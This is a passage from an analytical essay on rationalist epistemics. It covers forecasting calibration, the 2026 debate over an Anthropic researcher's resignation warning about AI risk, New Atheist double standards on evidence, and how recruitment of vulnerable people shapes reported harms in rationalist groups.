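Rationalists can answer the charge of selective memory better than most groups, because some of them write down probabilities in advance and check them afterwards. Events that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Alexander published dozens of predictions a year from 2014, graded them in public, and mostly found his results close to the stated odds. In Keys's survey, people about to attend a CFAR workshop showed no reliable overconfidence, a fault that psychologists find in most groups, though the sample was small.

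A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about how any toss will land. Alexander also chose his own questions, many of them about his own life, and he is only one writer, and an unusually careful one. Most importantly, a prediction about next year's election can be checked on a known date. The woman in the sceptics' society might forecast elections very well and still never think to make a forecast about her school programme.

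The more serious gap is that nobody can score the community's most distinctive belief in this way, because if AI did kill everyone, no one would survive to record the result. Forecasters can score predictions about the steps along the way, such as how fast AI improves, and a good record on those should raise our trust somewhat. But someone could be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether people will act in time to prevent disaster.

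### The scrutiny of autumn 2026

That belief came under public attack in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, reports that he warned of unsafe development and of people underestimating what AI can do. Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that Coxon's announcement drew more than a hundred million views within a day, and that Anthropic's head of alignment science said publicly that many colleagues did believe AI could kill everyone.

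Duncan, a critic from outside the community, asks who the rationalists are and why the public should trust them. The essay opens with the Secular Solstice, a yearly ceremony that grew from a gathering of twenty friends in a New York apartment in 2011. In December 2025, nearly five hundred people attended it in a Berkeley music hall. A choir sang, the chandeliers went dark, and an organiser told the room that he didn't think humanity would make it. Duncan compares the ceremony to a religion, with songs, a shared story and a place to contemplate death.

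A ceremony is not evidence either way about how dangerous AI is, since people also hold vigils about real wars. But it makes disagreement harder. Someone who has mourned for humanity with her friends, and who then decides that AI will probably turn out fine, has to tell them that they were grieving over a mistake. She may find it easier to look for a flaw in the reassuring argument. Duncan's essay discusses the community's love affairs, patrons and politics at length. Much of this is beside the point, but doubters do have more to lose when their friends, partners, employers and funders all belong to one circle.

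According to the summary of the conclusion in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), the warning may be sincere, but the people who assess AI systems and the people whose systems they assess belong to the same core of forty or fifty acquaintances. The summary's proposed remedy is compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, went further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He thinks the fear was heartfelt but that the public should hear such a warning as the message of an organised movement, not as a programmer's sudden discovery. Whether or not he is right about this resignation, a resignation can be weaker evidence of danger if the employee was already convinced of it when she arrived. Suppose an employee with no earlier opinion would quit in alarm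 20% of the time if her laboratory were reckless and 2% of the time if it weren't. Her leaving should multiply the odds that it is reckless by ten. If another employee arrived already convinced, and would quit 90% of the time at a reckless laboratory and 60% of the time at a careful one, her leaving should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

Rationalists have good replies. This calculation makes the resignation weaker evidence but doesn't weaken the argument for the danger, and a person can acquire a true belief from friends. Coxon's decision to give up valuable shares, which Duncan reports, also shows that the belief was sincere, though people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. The best reply is that some people who share the worry came to it in a different way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, spent their careers outside the community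 and had good reason to be proud of their work. Yet in 2023 both signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Such agreement is stronger evidence the more independent it is. Futures Garden traces the intellectual ancestry of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalists. If that is even partly right, a survey of worried employees at those companies would partly be counting people who had read the same essays. Rationalists could accept Duncan's remedy of outside checks without admitting to any bias, because such checks work whether or not the insiders are right, and people who prize reasoning ought to want them.

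### The New Atheists

Like rationalists, New Atheists built a movement on standards of evidence. The former New Atheist whose Skeptic essay describes selective scrutiny thinks the movement was the first in history to commit itself to the highest standards on such weighty questions. The essay sets out how New Atheists argued about prayer and then how many of them argued about politics.

Rationalist groups had a strong case against claims that prayer heals. Nobody could explain how it would work, and the best-known trial, which followed nearly 1,800 heart-bypass patients, found no benefit from the prayers of strangers. Some of the patients who knew that people were praying for them did slightly worse.

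On politics, the author says, the same people revise their claims so that evidence can no longer refute them. In one example, people claim that employers pay women less than men for the same work. Economists show that the gap is much smaller among people with similar jobs, hours and experience. People then keep the claim alive by saying that sexism shapes which jobs women get. The author compares this to believers who place God in whatever science hasn't yet explained, and sees the same pattern in arguments about racism in police shootings.

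This can be a retreat or a correction. Suppose a firm employs a hundred men and a hundred women, and pays managers $60,000 and clerks $30,000. Fifty of the men and ten of the women are managers. Men earn $45,000 on average and women $33,000, but men and women in the same job earn the same. An economist who compares only people in the same job will find no discrimination. Yet if the firm passes over good women for promotion, discrimination accounts for the entire $12,000 gap. If women there seldom apply for the managers' jobs, the explanation may be different. Finding out requires looking at promotions. A person who moves from the first claim to the second is rationalising only if she wouldn't accept the answer.

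The author's own evidence is open to the same complaint. The essay cites the economist Roland Fryer, who found no racial difference in police shootings, but leaves out another finding from the same paper. He reported that police used lesser force, such as pushing and handcuffing, considerably more often against Black and Hispanic people, and that allowing for the circumstances narrowed this gap without closing it. Other researchers have objected that if officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, records of those stops will hide some of the bias. The author also relies on Kahan for the idea that intelligent people are better at rationalising, which the largest test has since failed to confirm.

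Nearly all the political examples show the left relaxing its standards. A reader on the right will probably find the pattern obvious, while a reader on the left will think the critic has mistaken disagreement for dishonesty. Each can name real flaws in the other's studies. The author may have chosen these cases because New Atheists mostly leaned left, which would be a good reason, or because the cases were annoying, and the text doesn't show which.

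Part of the double standard also has an innocent explanation. A doctor who gives a hormone knows roughly what it does in the body, but nobody knows of any way a stranger's prayer could affect a patient. Like Nora with her study, a person may fairly believe one weak study and not another, but cannot fairly overlook missing patients in either. In the author's best examples, the double standard was unfair, because New Atheists dismissed criticism of short follow-up or heavy dropout as bad faith when they would have raised the same points against a study of prayer.

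The author deserves credit for ending the essay by asking how anyone can know they aren't doing the same thing, and for answering that everybody does it. As a former member's testimony, the essay shows that some people who were proud of their standards dropped them when it suited them. The author doesn't say whether New Atheists did this more or less than the churchgoers they argued with.

### Who joins, and who gets noticed

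Most of these cases reached the public because they were extraordinary. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abusive workplaces and violent deaths are common, but a reporter is more likely to write about a killing if the suspects have unusual beliefs, such as a theory about the hemispheres of the brain. The six deaths linked to the Zizians also count as a single event when estimating how often rationalist groups turn violent.

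Nobody knows how many groups rationalists have formed. Half a dozen strange ones would be an alarming 10% of sixty shared houses, camps and small organisations, but only 1% of six hundred. We also don't know the rate among similar people who live and work together, such as members of meditation centres, political communes or young companies whose founders share a flat. The successes are hard to judge too, because nobody has counted how many of the confident warnings from LessWrong were false alarms.

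Brennan also found that most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions. Many were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay rent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Transgender people whose families had cut them off were especially likely to be among them. An essay that promises to improve a reader's thinking and life appeals most to people whose lives are going badly, and they also find it hardest to leave a group.

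Recruitment alone could make a harmless community look dangerous. Suppose a vulnerable person has a 1 in 50 chance of ending up in an abusive group, wherever she goes, and anyone else has a 1 in 500 chance. In a town where 10% of people are vulnerable, about 4 in every 1,000 will end up in such a group. In a community where 30% are vulnerable, about 7 in every 1,000 will, almost double, although the community has added no danger of its own. Brennan would say the community does add some danger, by giving people reasons to distrust ordinary advice and telling them the fate of the world depends on what they do.

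Rationalists' good record could also come from recruitment. A forum that attracts people who enjoy disagreeing with experts will contain some who took the virus or AI seriously early, whether or not reading the forum improved their judgement. It will also contain people whose unusual views on medicine, diet or physics are wrong. A researcher could begin to separate the effect of recruitment from that of the forum by choosing everyone who joined in a given year, before their successes or failures were known, and following them alongside people of the same age, schooling and temperament who joined something else.
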